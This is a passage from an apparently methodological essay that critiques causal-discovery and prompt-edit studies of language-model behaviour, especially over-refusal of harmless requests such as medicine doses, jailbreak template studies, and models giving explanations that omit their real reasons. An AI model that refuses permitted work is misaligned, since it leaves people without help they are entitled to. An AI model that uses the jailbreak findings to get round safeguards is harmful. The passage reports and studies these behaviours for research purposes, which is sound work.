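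The arrows from the instructions to the code deserve more trust than those in the other half of the graph, because Ji and colleagues chose the instructions themselves. As long as their choice didn't depend on the problem, any difference in the code between problems with and without an instruction is an effect of that instruction, and establishing this doesn't require a discovery algorithm.

The estimated effect of an instruction depends on what it is compared with. In a pilot study, an instruction to shorten the problem raised the share of identical solutions by 5.3 percentage points compared with the original wording. Rephrasing with no particular instruction raised it by 2.9 points, so the instruction to shorten accounts for only about 2.4 points.

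The arrows from linguistic features to code are inferred from observational data. A hard problem may need a longer description and also lead to worse code, whatever the wording. If the features don't fully capture difficulty, then difficulty is a latent common cause, and DiBS will draw an arrow from length to bad code.

Many of the features also measure nearly the same thing. The graph for GPT-Neo includes two measures of lexical variety, the root and the corrected type-token ratio. For a text with t distinct words out of n, the standard definitions are t/√n and t/√(2n). The first is always √2 times the second, so no data could show which of the two affects the code.

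Ji and colleagues used the graph to explain the instructions' effects. For each affected code measure, they looked up the linguistic features that lead to it and estimated how much each contributes. For GPT-Neo, the reading times for fast and slow readers were the two features mainly responsible for the effect of the "fluent" instruction on syntax errors. Both are presumably multiples of the word count.

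Another feature, the variety of determiners (words like "the" and "some"), came up 12 times for GPT-Neo. Ji and colleagues thought this was implausible as a real influence and took it as a sign that the model had memorised its training data. The feature could equally be a stand-in for something else in the text. Better evidence for memorisation is that GPT-Neo wrote the same code after they changed one problem from counting lowercase letters to counting uppercase letters.

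Some later work on code does not use causal discovery. *CodeSCM* (2025) starts from a graph specified in advance and estimates effects by intervening on parts of the prompt. It finds that input-output examples, in addition to the plain-language instructions, significantly influence the generated code.

### Why good predictions don't test the arrows

Ji and colleagues had no correct graph to compare their graphs with, so they checked whether these could predict the code measures. For nine of the ten measures, the graphs explained between 62 and 92 per cent of the variance (R²).

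The tenth measure was the number of potential security bugs. GPT-Neo's code had none, and its graph got an R² of 1.0. Any graph would have, even one with no edges, because the count was always zero. For GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, whose code had 13 and 4 such bugs, R² was below 0.2. Ji and colleagues left this measure out of their later analysis.

The more general problem appears in an example that they give when motivating their method. The difficulty of a problem, Z, influences the quality of the prompt, X, and both influence the quality of the code, Y. If we ignore noise, the equation

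Y = 21Z + 10b₁ + b₂

predicts Y perfectly, where b₁ and b₂ are constants. X doesn't appear in it, so anyone who relied on the equation would conclude that better prompts don't improve the code. Ji and colleagues use this to argue that accurate prediction isn't enough, but prediction is also how they verify their graphs.

The hospital would have the same difficulty. Suppose one assistant reacts to doses and another reacts only to emergencies that the staff did not record. Both refuse 20 per cent of prompts with a dose and 5 per cent of the rest. A graph with the arrow D → R predicts next month's refusals equally well for both assistants. Their refusal rates differ only when someone deletes the doses from the prompts. The rate for the edited prompts then falls to 5 per cent for the first assistant and stays at 20 per cent for the second.

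Predictive accuracy can't determine the directions of a graph's arrows, even when no common cause is missing. The graphs P → D → R and P ← D → R fit every possible table equally well because they imply the same independences.

Testing predictions on new prompts can reveal missing edges, though. If the graph includes all the direct causes of refusal, then adding other features to those causes shouldn't improve the predictions. An improvement would show that the features and refusal violate the Markov condition for that graph.

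Ji and colleagues ran one test by intervention. They used the graph to choose combinations of rephrasing instructions that should make the code more similar to a reference solution, and then tried them. For GPT-4, similarity rose by 0.075 from a baseline of 0.487, compared with 0.045 for the best single instruction. For GPT-Neo, the chosen combinations made the code less similar than the original wording did. The success with GPT-4 supports the estimated effects of the instructions, which already came from experiments. It provides little evidence about the linguistic features between the instructions and the code, since one can choose good instructions without knowing how they work.

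### A graph of replies from seven models

*A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the published study closest to the hospital's problem. The study combined 50 harmful requests with 100 templates and sent the resulting 5,000 prompts to seven models released in 2023 and 2024, which gave 35,000 rows of data. Each row has 37 prompt features and five yes-or-no columns for the type of reply: harmful content, a warning, a refusal, positive guidance or a neutral answer. A reply can have more than one type.

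The main algorithm combines a language model with DAG-GNN, a gradient-based method that learns an acyclic graph with a neural network. The language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and training pushes these numbers towards the recorded features. DAG-GNN then receives each number multiplied by the matching feature, instead of the feature alone. If training succeeds completely, the two are equal and the multiplication squares each feature, which changes counts but leaves yes-or-no features, coded as 0 or 1, unchanged. If it doesn't, every column of DAG-GNN's input also contains information from the rest of the text, and an edge between two columns may come from that information.

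Pan and colleagues describe the reply columns as the predictions of a classifier that reads only the prompt, but their pseudocode uses the recorded reply types. If the columns held predictions, all seven models would have the same values for the same prompt, and the graph would describe the classifier more than the models.

Pan and colleagues also ran PC and DirectLiNGAM. Background knowledge restricted all three algorithms to 628 possible arrows:

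| Algorithm | Edges | Share of the 628 allowed | Neighbours per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 174 | 28% | 8 |
| DAG-GNN with a language model | 213 | 34% | 10 |
| DirectLiNGAM | 381 | 61% | 18 |

Pan and colleagues give lower percentages, such as 12 per cent for their own graph, because they divide by 1,764, the number of cells in a 42-by-42 table of the variables. That total includes arrows from a variable to itself and arrows that the background knowledge rules out. They consider PC's graph too sparse and DirectLiNGAM's too dense, and call their own an optimal balance. But having a number of edges between those of two other graphs doesn't make a graph more likely to be correct.

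The three graphs are nested, so all of PC's edges appear in the other two. All three algorithms assume that no common cause is missing, so a latent common cause could create the same false arrow in each, and their agreement doesn't rule this out. The source of a template could be such a cause. Pan and colleagues took some templates from public sources and wrote others by hand. If developers had trained their models to refuse well-known public wordings, and those wordings shared a style, the style would be associated with refusal without affecting it.

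### Features that contain one another

Twenty-seven of the 37 features form a three-level hierarchy. Three record the broad type of the template, seven record narrower categories within the types, and 17 record specific properties within the categories. By definition, a template with a specific property also belongs to the category above it. A drug's name and its class are related in the same way, and this relation can make PC delete true edges here too. One category contains only one specific property, so the columns for that category and that property should be nearly identical.

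The hierarchy also produces edges that aren't causal. Pan and colleagues highlight one path through their graph as an example of a logical chain of causes, but its first arrow runs from a type of template to a property that belongs to that type. Nobody could add the property without also adding the type, just as nobody can ask about morphine without asking about an opioid.

The remaining ten features include the template's length and several counts of its contents. These overlap, as the hospital's columns for length and number of steps do.

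### One hundred templates behind 35,000 rows

By their definitions, most of the features describe the template, not the request. Each template fills 350 rows, one for each combination of request and model, and these features have the same values in all 350. The table therefore contains 100 observations for an edge between two such features.

A test that treats the 35,000 rows as independent makes chance associations look certain. If two features are unrelated, their correlation across 100 templates will typically be around 0.1 in either direction, and the test counts anything above 0.01 as significant. It would find an association in about nine out of ten unrelated pairs.

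Repetition can also cause PC to delete true edges. Seven yes-or-no features have 128 combinations of values, so holding seven features fixed could come close to identifying the template. No other feature varies within a template, so every remaining test that holds seven features fixed would find independence. PC's graph of 174 edges may therefore include many false edges and omit true ones.

The data provide more information about edges from features to replies, because replies vary within a template. If replies to the same template have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the effective sample size is about 330.

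The repetition also affects how well the classifier seems to work. Pan and colleagues set aside 5,000 of the rows for validation and balanced the two parts by reply type. If the split was otherwise random, nearly every validation prompt also appears in the training data with another model's reply. In that case, the classifier's F1 score of 0.81 measures how well it performs on prompts it saw in training. Testing it on unfamiliar wording would require setting aside whole templates.

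### Seven models in one graph

The table has no column for which model wrote each reply. This is less harmful than it was for the hospital that replaced its assistant halfway through, because all seven models received the same 5,000 prompts. The choice of model is unrelated to the features, so it can't be a common cause of a feature and a reply.

The graph still describes an average over the models, so opposite effects in different models can cancel out, and an arrow may reflect an effect found in only one or two of them. Three of the seven models are versions of Qwen, so three sevenths of the rows come from that family.

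Ji and colleagues ran their algorithm separately for each model because earlier research had found that the graphs can differ a lot between models. They also found differences. The instruction to shorten a problem mostly affected syntax errors for GPT-Neo, similarity to the reference solution for GPT-3.5-Turbo and the pass rate for GPT-4.

Pooling needs more care when each row of data is a different model. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) looks for causal relations between a few underlying abilities that could explain models' benchmark scores. Many models are modified versions of the same base model and inherit several abilities from it, so Jin and colleagues treat the base model as a common cause and control for it.

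Pan and colleagues' graph also averages over requests. All 50 requests are harmful, and models usually refuse them when asked directly. Even if every arrow were right, the graph couldn't show why a model refuses a harmless question about medicines.

### Machine labels and opposite replies with the same causes

Pan and colleagues computed features such as length with fixed rules, and used GPT-4o to label those that depend on meaning or style. They checked a sample by hand. Even a small rate of labeling errors can add false edges, as shown earlier. GPT-4o is also one of the seven models in the table, so if it misreads a template, the mistake could affect both the label and its reply, which would link the two.

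A language model also sorted the replies. It was told to count a reply as a refusal only when the replying model directly said that it couldn't do something, for example because it is an AI. A reply that politely steered the user elsewhere counted as guidance. The hospital's refusal label might well cover both, so an arrow into this refusal column wouldn't necessarily hold for the hospital's label.

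Pan and colleagues list five direct causes for each type of reply, and the lists are surprisingly similar. The lists for harmful content and for warnings are identical. The list for refusals shares four of its five causes with them, although a refusal is the opposite of a harmful answer.

These findings are consistent, because an arrow has no sign and a feature that makes harmful answers more likely may make refusals less likely. Warnings can also accompany other types of reply. But without signs, the lists show only that a feature matters, not whether it raises or lowers refusals.

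There are also less favorable explanations. Pan and colleagues chose the five entries by how often they occur together with the reply type, which favors common features in every list. Alternatively, the features may mostly distinguish the templates. Some templates get very different replies from others, and any feature that happens to separate the two groups would then seem to cause every type of reply. This would be expected under the star graph, in which the text is the common cause of every column.

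Signed effects for each model would help decide between these explanations. A feature that increased harmful answers and reduced refusals by similar amounts in all seven models would be much more likely to be a real cause than one whose effects varied in sign.

### What the shuffling check rules out

Pan and colleagues tested their graph by randomising which features went with which replies and learning a new graph. The new graph had 78 edges, compared with 213 in the original. The structural Hamming distance between them, which is the number of edges one has to add, remove or reverse to turn one graph into the other, was 135. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), this distance doesn't measure whether the graphs lead to the right causal effects, for which there is a separate measure, the structural intervention distance.

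The distance of 135, which Pan and colleagues describe as high, is the smallest possible between a graph with 213 edges and one with 78, because at least 135 edges have to be removed to turn the first into the second. Any edge that appeared only in the shuffled graph or pointed the other way would have raised the total. So all 78 edges of the shuffled graph are also in the original, with the same directions, and more than a third of the original's edges survived the randomisation.

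Whether this is a problem depends on which edges survived. Randomising the replies shouldn't affect associations between features, so edges between features ought to remain. If all 78 surviving edges are between features, and no such edges were lost, then the 135 lost edges all involved replies. Each type of reply would have had 25 to 27 of the 37 features as direct causes, so the algorithm would have done little to narrow them down. If instead some of the 78 edges lead to replies, the algorithm found causes for replies that had been randomised and so had none.

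Another possibility is that the training broke down. The error in matching the language model's numbers to the recorded columns rose from 0.01 to 0.68. Only five of the 42 columns describe replies, so guessing 0.5 for each would add only about 0.03 to the error. The shuffling seems to have disrupted the features as well, and some edges may have disappeared for that reason.

The shuffling check rules out an algorithm that always produces the same graph regardless of the data, because shuffling would not have changed that graph. However, the check can't distinguish causes from other associations, because shuffling destroys both. An edge that exists only because of a latent common cause would disappear just as a true causal edge would.

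Shuffling single rows is also too easy a test for this table, because it breaks up the templates. A fairer test would keep each template's 350 replies together and swap these blocks between templates. Chance associations among the 100 templates would then be as common as in the real data, and the number of edges from features to replies would show how many to expect by chance.

As further evidence, Pan and colleagues report that the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.66 on shuffled data, a score they call near random. Shuffled data leave the classifier nothing to learn, so the 0.66 mainly reflects how well it can do by predicting the most common types of reply. The classifier also scored 0.80 when they trained it without the graph, so the graph's arrows add little to its accuracy.

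Strengthening the features in the graph changed the models' replies, but this kind of rewriting also changes other properties of the text, so the result doesn't confirm any particular arrow.

### Diagnoses, film reviews and a judge's preferences

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) did a more careful study on harmless tasks, *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*. They learned graphs for Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-OSS-20b on three tasks: diagnosing migraine, sinusitis or influenza from 1,448 invented patient descriptions, classifying 2,096 film reviews as positive or negative, and picking the better of two answers to a question from Reddit.

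Of the algorithms used in these studies, σ-CG is the most similar to FCI. Like FCI, it uses independence tests and allows for latent common causes, but it also allows for cycles, which the FCI set-up for the hospital does not.

The model under study proposes the features and then records which of the possible answers each feature supports in each text. For the diagnoses, "headache" can have eight values, one for each set of diseases it might point to, including none. These values capture how the model interprets the text, as intended, but they also contain information about the outcome. If a model records that a description's fever points to influenza and then diagnoses influenza, the resulting edge partly reflects agreement between two of its answers. For the reviews, some features, such as "Recommendation" and "OverallQuality", are nearly the same as the outcome.

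Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues interpret the graph as a path from the text through these features to the answer. But the model records the features in separate requests, so it may not have used them when it answered.

Real texts cover few combinations of features, so the model writes more. It starts from an original text and tries to change one feature at a time, in a chain of up to 11 rounds. The new text enters the table if the intended feature changed and no more than one or two others did. Otherwise, the model tries again, up to five times.

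This solves the shortage of rows but makes the independence tests somewhat less reliable. The texts in a chain are closely related, so they again provide less information than the same number of independent texts would. The filter also selects texts by their recorded values. If several features naturally change together, it discards the edits in which they do, so the features will seem less related than they are.

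Each accepted edit is also a small experiment, because we know which feature it was meant to change and have the model's answers before and after. The simplest analysis would compare those answers directly. The table could instead include a column for the intended change, which would serve the same purpose as the hospital's column for who saw the entry form. Putting all the texts into one table without such a column loses most of the advantage of having experiments.

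Like Ji and colleagues, they checked the graphs by prediction. They predicted the model's answer from the features with arrows into it, and compared this with predictions from other sets of features. The graph's choice did better than the average alternative for every model and task:

| Model | Diagnosis | Film reviews | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 67% (61%) | 80% (77%) | 79% (74%) |
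| gpt-OSS-20b | 67% (59%) | 84% (78%) | 83% (78%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% (56%) | 80% (75%) | 64% (62%) |

The figures are the share of answers predicted correctly, with the average for the alternatives in brackets. The comparison favours the graph because it excludes every alternative that contains all the graph's direct causes. If four of five features are direct causes in the graph, the remaining alternatives have 2.4 features on average, and more features usually allow better predictions. Testing the excluded sets would show whether anything else improves the prediction once the direct causes are known, which is the part of the Markov condition that prediction can test.

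The language models answered at temperature zero, so the text should practically determine the diagnosis, yet the direct causes predict only about two thirds of the diagnoses correctly. Either the features leave out much of what affects the language models' answers, or the statistical model used for prediction is too simple, because it doesn't allow for features that matter only in combination.

The features for the diagnoses were similar across the three models and matched the symptoms that the creators of the descriptions had used, but the graphs differed. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues conclude that the models reason differently. They may be right, but confirming this would require knowing how much two graphs of the same model differ, and they proposed the features only once for each model because of the cost. When they learned graphs from growing amounts of data, the graphs for Gemini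 and Qwen eventually stopped changing, while those for gpt-OSS kept changing slightly.

The paper also acknowledges that the model's mistakes in labelling and rewriting can spread through the whole procedure, and that the predictions test only direct causes, not longer chains.

Two of their decisions would improve a study of refusals. When comparing answers, they learned a separate graph for each question, because what makes a good answer about nutrition has little to do with what makes a good one about programming. The reasons for refusing a question about insulin and one about sleeping pills may differ as much. They also presented each pair of answers in both orders throughout, because swapping the order changed the model's choice in over 30 per cent of cases. An analysis of the answers' content alone would have missed this effect.

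### Graphs inside the model, and studies of over-refusal

Some researchers learn graphs from a model's internal state instead. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then used a gradient-based method to learn an acyclic graph over these features.

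Internal features have the advantage that researchers can intervene on them directly, without rewriting any text. Meherab and colleagues scored their graphs by how much such interventions affected later features. Interventions guided by the graph scored 5.7, compared with 1.0 for random ones and 2.5 for those based on a ranking of the features without a graph. This is stronger evidence than prediction because it comes from changing the features. It shows that the graph is good at finding influential features, though a graph could do this even if many of its arrows were wrong. The test also leaves open which properties of a prompt activate those features.

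The hospital would most like to explain over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which researchers have studied with methods other than causal graphs. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) uses gradients to measure how strongly each word contributes to a refusal by Llama 3.1 8B. In a request for a "dangerous" cake recipe that could "explode with flavor", the alarming words contributed far more than the harmless context. The hospital could usefully add a column to its table for whether a prompt contains an alarming word in a harmless sense. But a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the numbers that represent a word, so it may not predict the effect of replacing the word, which is a much larger change.

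*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) intervenes on a Llama model's internals. It uses pairs of prompts, one that the model refused and one that it answered, and copies the output of a single attention head, one of the model's many small processing units, from the answered prompt into the refused one. Even the most effective heads turned only 3 of 49 over-refusals into answers. The true rate is uncertain with so few cases, but it seems that no single head determines whether this model refuses. A causal graph with one or two strong arrows into refusal would be a surprising summary of such a model, unless many heads respond to the same property of the prompt.

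## Experiments that change the prompt

The researchers who learned graphs from real models could all have edited the prompts and run the models again, so none of them had to rely on observation alone. The hospital's staff can do the same by adding a dose to a prompt that lacks one, sending both versions to the assistant and comparing the replies.

Suppose researchers toss a coin for each collected prompt and make sure that the prompt mentions a dose if the coin lands heads, and doesn't if it lands tails. Because the toss is unrelated to whether the writer was in an emergency, or to anything else that nobody recorded, the two groups differ in these respects only by chance. If the assistant refuses 20 per cent of the heads group and 5 per cent of the tails group, the edits caused the difference.

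This argument doesn't use faithfulness, because the experiment produces an estimate with a margin of error instead of deleting edges. If an edit has two effects that cancel, the estimate will be close to zero, which correctly describes what the edit does on average.

A language model is also easier to experiment on than a patient. The assistant retains nothing from earlier conversations, so the staff can send it both versions of the same prompt as often as they like. They should send the versions in random order, in case the provider updates the assistant partway through the experiment.

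### A factorial experiment on the hospital's prompts

A factorial experiment varies several features at once and tries every combination. The staff could take 200 real opening prompts and write eight versions of each: with and without a dose, with and without a stated profession, and in a long and a short form. They send each version k times. Let r̂ᵢ(d, p, l) be the share of refusals among the k replies to one version of prompt i. The effect of the dose on that prompt, averaged over the four combinations of the other two features, is:

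```
Δᵢ = ¼ × Σ over p, l of [ r̂ᵢ(1, p, l) − r̂ᵢ(0, p, l) ]

estimated effect = mean(Δᵢ)
standard error   = standard deviation(Δᵢ) / √(number of prompts)
```

This standard error clusters by prompt, which means that it counts a prompt with all its versions and replies as one observation. Suppose that mentioning a dose raises the chance of a refusal by 75 points for a fifth of the prompts and does nothing to the rest. The average effect is 15 points, and the standard deviation between prompts is 30 points. If the sampling variance of a single reply averages 0.02, as in the earlier example, the standard errors are:

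| Prompts | Replies per version | Replies in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1,600 | 2.2 points |
| 200 | 5 | 8,000 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 1.0 point |

Adding prompts reduces the standard error far more than adding replies to the same prompts. An analysis that treated the 8,000 replies to 200 prompts as independent would report a standard error of 0.7 points, a third of the correct one. Repeated replies are still useful if the staff want to know which prompts are in the affected fifth.

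The design also reveals features that matter only in combination. For example, the assistant that refuses only when profession and vocabulary are mismatched would have a refusal rate of 100 per cent in the mismatched cells and 0 per cent in the others.

With ten features there are 1,024 versions of each prompt, but the staff can write just a few, using combinations of features drawn at random for each prompt. Every reply then contributes to all ten estimates.

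### Automated experiments on unexpected replies

A factorial experiment requires someone to choose the features first. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this choice as well. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from the WildChat logs.
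2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single reply. This question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
3. An agent proposes explanations and tests them with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit it collects 30 new replies and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
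4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the final explanation.

In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a piece of code with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 replies Gemma gave the wrong range, treating "max" as the upper limit. The agent then renamed the parameters:

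| Parameter names | Replies with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| a, min | 17% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

The two names cause the error almost only when they appear together. Replacing either name in the original code removes most of the errors. A researcher who started with neutral names and added just one of the originals would have seen hardly any effect, and might have concluded that names are harmless. The surrounding code made no difference, since Gemma made the mistake in 93 per cent of replies when the function appeared alone.

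Karvonen and colleagues relied only on the measured results of the edits, not on the written explanations, because many of the explanations probably leave out something important. They turned the results into claims that a given edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped everything in between. With 30 replies to each version of the prompt, the standard error of a change is at most 13 points, so few of the true claims can be due to chance.

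For Gemma, 1,408 investigations gave 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues kept 1,294 of them after removing vague explanations, balancing true and false claims, and discarding edits that changed several things or whose results they couldn't reproduce. They then tested how well other models could judge the claims from the conversation alone. The score was the probability that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.82, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.81 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.79. Opus correctly judged 73 per cent of the edits that mattered and 74 per cent of those that didn't.

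Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictors three tools that describe Gemma's internal activity in words or as a list of active features. None improved any predictor's score, and one lowered Gemini's to 0.65. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

Training on the results of such experiments taught two Qwen models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own replies about as well as Opus could. But in a test with two small models, each predicted the other's behaviour just as well after training on the same data. They therefore seem to have learned from the examples rather than from any special access to themselves.

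These results suggest that if the hospital showed a refusal to a strong model and asked what caused it, the answer would often be wrong, even about large effects. A model's visible reasoning can mislead too. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was at the top of the list, and its reasoning mentioned how popular the show was. When the agent moved the show to the bottom, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 replies.

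CHIVE investigates one prompt at a time, so it could show that a dose changes the reply to a particular prompt, but not that this happens for a fifth of all prompts. This makes it better for suggesting features than for measuring their average effect. Karvonen and colleagues also note that most of the behaviours it found were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories.

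### Concepts that a language model edits

Some methods pool such experiments across prompts. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, wanted to know whether the reasons that models give for their answers match what actually changes the answers. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, such as the ages of two job candidates, and then rewrite the question with one concept removed or replaced. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every version 50 times. The effect of a concept is the average of this quantity over its edits:

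Σ P(y | edited) × ln[P(y | edited) / P(y | original)], summed over the possible answers y

The result is zero if the edit leaves the distribution of answers unchanged and positive otherwise, so it does not show the direction of a change. If an assistant refuses a prompt 20 per cent of the time, an edit that lowers this to 5 per cent and one that raises it to 38 per cent both have an effect of 0.09. A study of refusals should therefore also report the difference in refusal rates.

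The effect of a single edit is still very uncertain after fifty replies, so Matton and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to all the questions together. It assumes that concepts in the same category, such as people's identities, tend to have effects of similar size. When one question shows a large change, the model's estimate stays close to that change if identity affects the answers to many other questions, and shrinks towards zero if it rarely does. The hospital could use the same method to estimate the effect of a dose in individual prompts, but its model should allow for a typical direction of effect. Matton and colleagues left this out because the same concept can favour different answers in different questions.

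One of their two tasks used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, and some of the results involve the model declining to answer. In one question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets, a White woman asks about prices, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o mostly chose "Can't answer". It chose the person asking about prices 8 per cent of the time, but 95 per cent of the time when the question left out both people's identities. It never gave identity as a reason in its explanations.

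The other task used 30 questions from medical licensing exams. In one question, Claude's choice of treatment depended more on the patient's mental state on arrival than on any other concept. Its explanations never mentioned her mental state, but they almost always mentioned her vital signs, which affected the choice much less.

### Stating a profession

The hospital might expect its assistant to be more helpful to people who state a medical profession. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested the equivalent for lawyers and found the opposite. They took 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, 200 from each of five categories such as violence, and sent them to four small models that a court could run on its own computers. Each prompt went out as it was and again after an opening statement. In one version the user was a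 defence lawyer, and in another "legal counsel working for a national supreme court". The researchers also translated the prompts and the supreme court statement into French and German. The table gives the percentage of refusals without and with the statement:

| Model | Lawyer, English | Supreme court, English | Supreme court, French | Supreme court, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 → 11.1 | 7.3 → 13.2 | 16.8 → 46.9 | 16.5 → 53.3 |
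| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7 → 15.2 | 10.7 → 21.8 | 6.3 → 12.7 | 4.0 → 7.4 |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6 → 14.3 | 5.6 → 12.2 | 1.4 → 25.1 | 1.9 → 3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2 → 3.8 | 2.2 → 2.6 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.3 |

Kucherenko and colleagues summarise the increase as a factor of 2 to 20. In English, the factor was between 1.4 and 2.6 for the three models that clearly reacted, and only Apertus in French came close to 20. Qwen hardly refused anything. The results differ a great deal between languages, but some of the difference could come from the wording of the machine translations.

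The pairs were analysed with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose label changed. If the statement had no effect, about as many prompts should switch from an answer to a refusal as from a refusal to an answer. As in the factorial design, pairing removes differences between prompts from the comparison.

In a follow-up, the models had to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments. Adding the statement raised Llama's refusals from 19 to 69 per cent in English and from 13 to 23 per cent in French, but only from 26 to 29 per cent in German. The paragraphs came from only 200 judgments, but the test treats them as independent. Clustering by judgment wouldn't change the conclusion for English, but it might for German. Gemma refused almost no paragraphs with or without the statement, although the statement had doubled its refusals on the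 first set of prompts.

### Models, tasks and personas

A persona experiment varies whose perspective the model should take, for example by asking whether a Muslim person would call a text offensive. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) combined 15 personas with three classification tasks and nine prompt wordings. For each text, they drew ten random combinations of persona and wording and sent the resulting prompts to 16 models, which gave about two million replies.

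The choice of model affected the refusal rate most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87 per cent of the prompts and Qwen2.5 32B refused none. Averaged over all the models, the refusal rate was 15 per cent for this task, 6 per cent for rating politeness and 1 per cent for a logic task. Across personas, the rate ranged from 4 per cent for an able-bodied person to 15 per cent for a Black person.

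This ranking depends on which models were tested. Without the two Llama 2 models, which date from 2023, the highest refusal rate for offensiveness would have been 23 per cent instead of 87. The experiment also counted any reply beginning with "no," as a refusal, although an ordinary answer can begin that way.

The averages also don't show how the factors combine. Gemma 2 9B refused 13 per cent of the offensiveness prompts overall, but 40 per cent of those that allowed a free answer rather than just a label. About a third of the prompts allowed a free answer, so they account for nearly all of its refusals. It also refused almost nothing without a persona. Its refusals were therefore mostly limited to prompts that had a persona and allowed a free answer, even though wording came last in the overall ranking.

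### What else an edit changes

Random assignment guarantees that the edit caused the difference in refusals, but not that the intended feature did, because the researcher assigns a whole text. Matton and colleagues call concepts disentangled if it is possible to change one without changing the others or the rest of the text. Their method assumes this, but the assumption failed in the question about buying drugs. GPT-4o was supposed to edit only the two people's races but changed their genders too, so the jump from 8 to 95 per cent could be due to either change. Among the claims that Karvonen and colleagues examined, a judge flagged about a tenth of the edits for changing several things at once.

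Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, show how such an edit can affect a study's main conclusion. They asked two models to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia. In some conditions the user stated an identity, for example "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this". In others the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English. One model never refused. For the other, Gemma 3 12B, they report that dialect reduced refusals to almost zero, which they call a "dialect jailbreak".

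By their counts, Gemma failed to complete the sentence, without openly refusing, 630 times when the user claimed to be Black, 116 times with African American English and 95 times with standard English. This suggests that most of the drop came from leaving out the whole statement, including the job and the request for help, and not from the dialect. Only Singapore English, with 16, had fewer failures than standard English. The comparison between stated identities is cleaner because only one word changes. The chance of a refusal was 7.5 percentage points higher when users claimed to be Black than when they claimed to be White.

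The refusals may also be a side effect of the format. Of the 1,743 replies counted as refusals, only 38 openly declined. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, which is a reasonable response to half a sentence. An edited prompt can cause the same problem. If the staff delete the dose from "Is 400 mg too much?", the assistant may ask what the user means, and a judge may record that as a refusal.

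The hospital can guard against these problems in three ways:

- **Add a neutral edit.** A sentence of similar length that mentions no profession shows how much any added sentence matters. Kucherenko and colleagues had no such condition. The closest was a statement telling the model to ignore its restrictions, which didn't raise Gemma's refusals but almost quadrupled Llama's.
- **Use several wordings.** Kucherenko and colleagues reworded their statements and tried them on 200 prompts. Apertus refused 34 prompts after the original lawyer statement and 57 after the new one. That difference of about 12 points is larger than the average effect of the original statement in English, which was 9 points. One wording on a thousand prompts is still only one wording.
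- **Have someone check the edits.** In CHIVE, a model describes what changed between the two versions without knowing the result.

Testing several wordings of an edit also helps when the feature is ambiguous, as formality is. The average effect then describes the set of edits that the researchers chose. If the effects differ widely between wordings, the researchers should report each one separately.

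An effect also depends on which prompts the staff edit. A supreme court statement doubled Gemma's refusals on prompts chosen to look harmful but had no such effect on court documents. The hospital should therefore sample at random from the prompts its own users write. Even then, a factorial experiment gives common combinations the same weight as ones that hardly anyone writes. To estimate the effect on actual users, the staff can weight each combination by how often it occurs in the logs.

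### When logs are the only evidence

Experiments require a model that can still be queried. A provider may have withdrawn the version that someone complained about, leaving only its logs. Some of the models in Kireyev's study of chat logs may be withdrawn too. An outside researcher or a regulator may receive records but no access to the model. A provider may also suspend an account that sends thousands of suspicious prompts.

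Logs can also show whether people who state their profession write differently in other ways, for example by adding technical detail. An experiment that inserts a profession into finished prompts can't show this, and the staff need to know it to predict what would happen if they encouraged users to state their profession.

Another argument for observational discovery is that it can sort through hundreds of candidate features at once, whereas someone has to write and check every edit. This argument is weaker now that a CHIVE investigation with a dozen experiments costs about two dollars in fees for the investigating model. Discovery is still a reasonable way to shorten a long list, as long as the staff test the surviving features on prompts that weren't used to choose them. The same test would show which arrows in earlier graphs of language models are real.

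### Logs and experiments in one table

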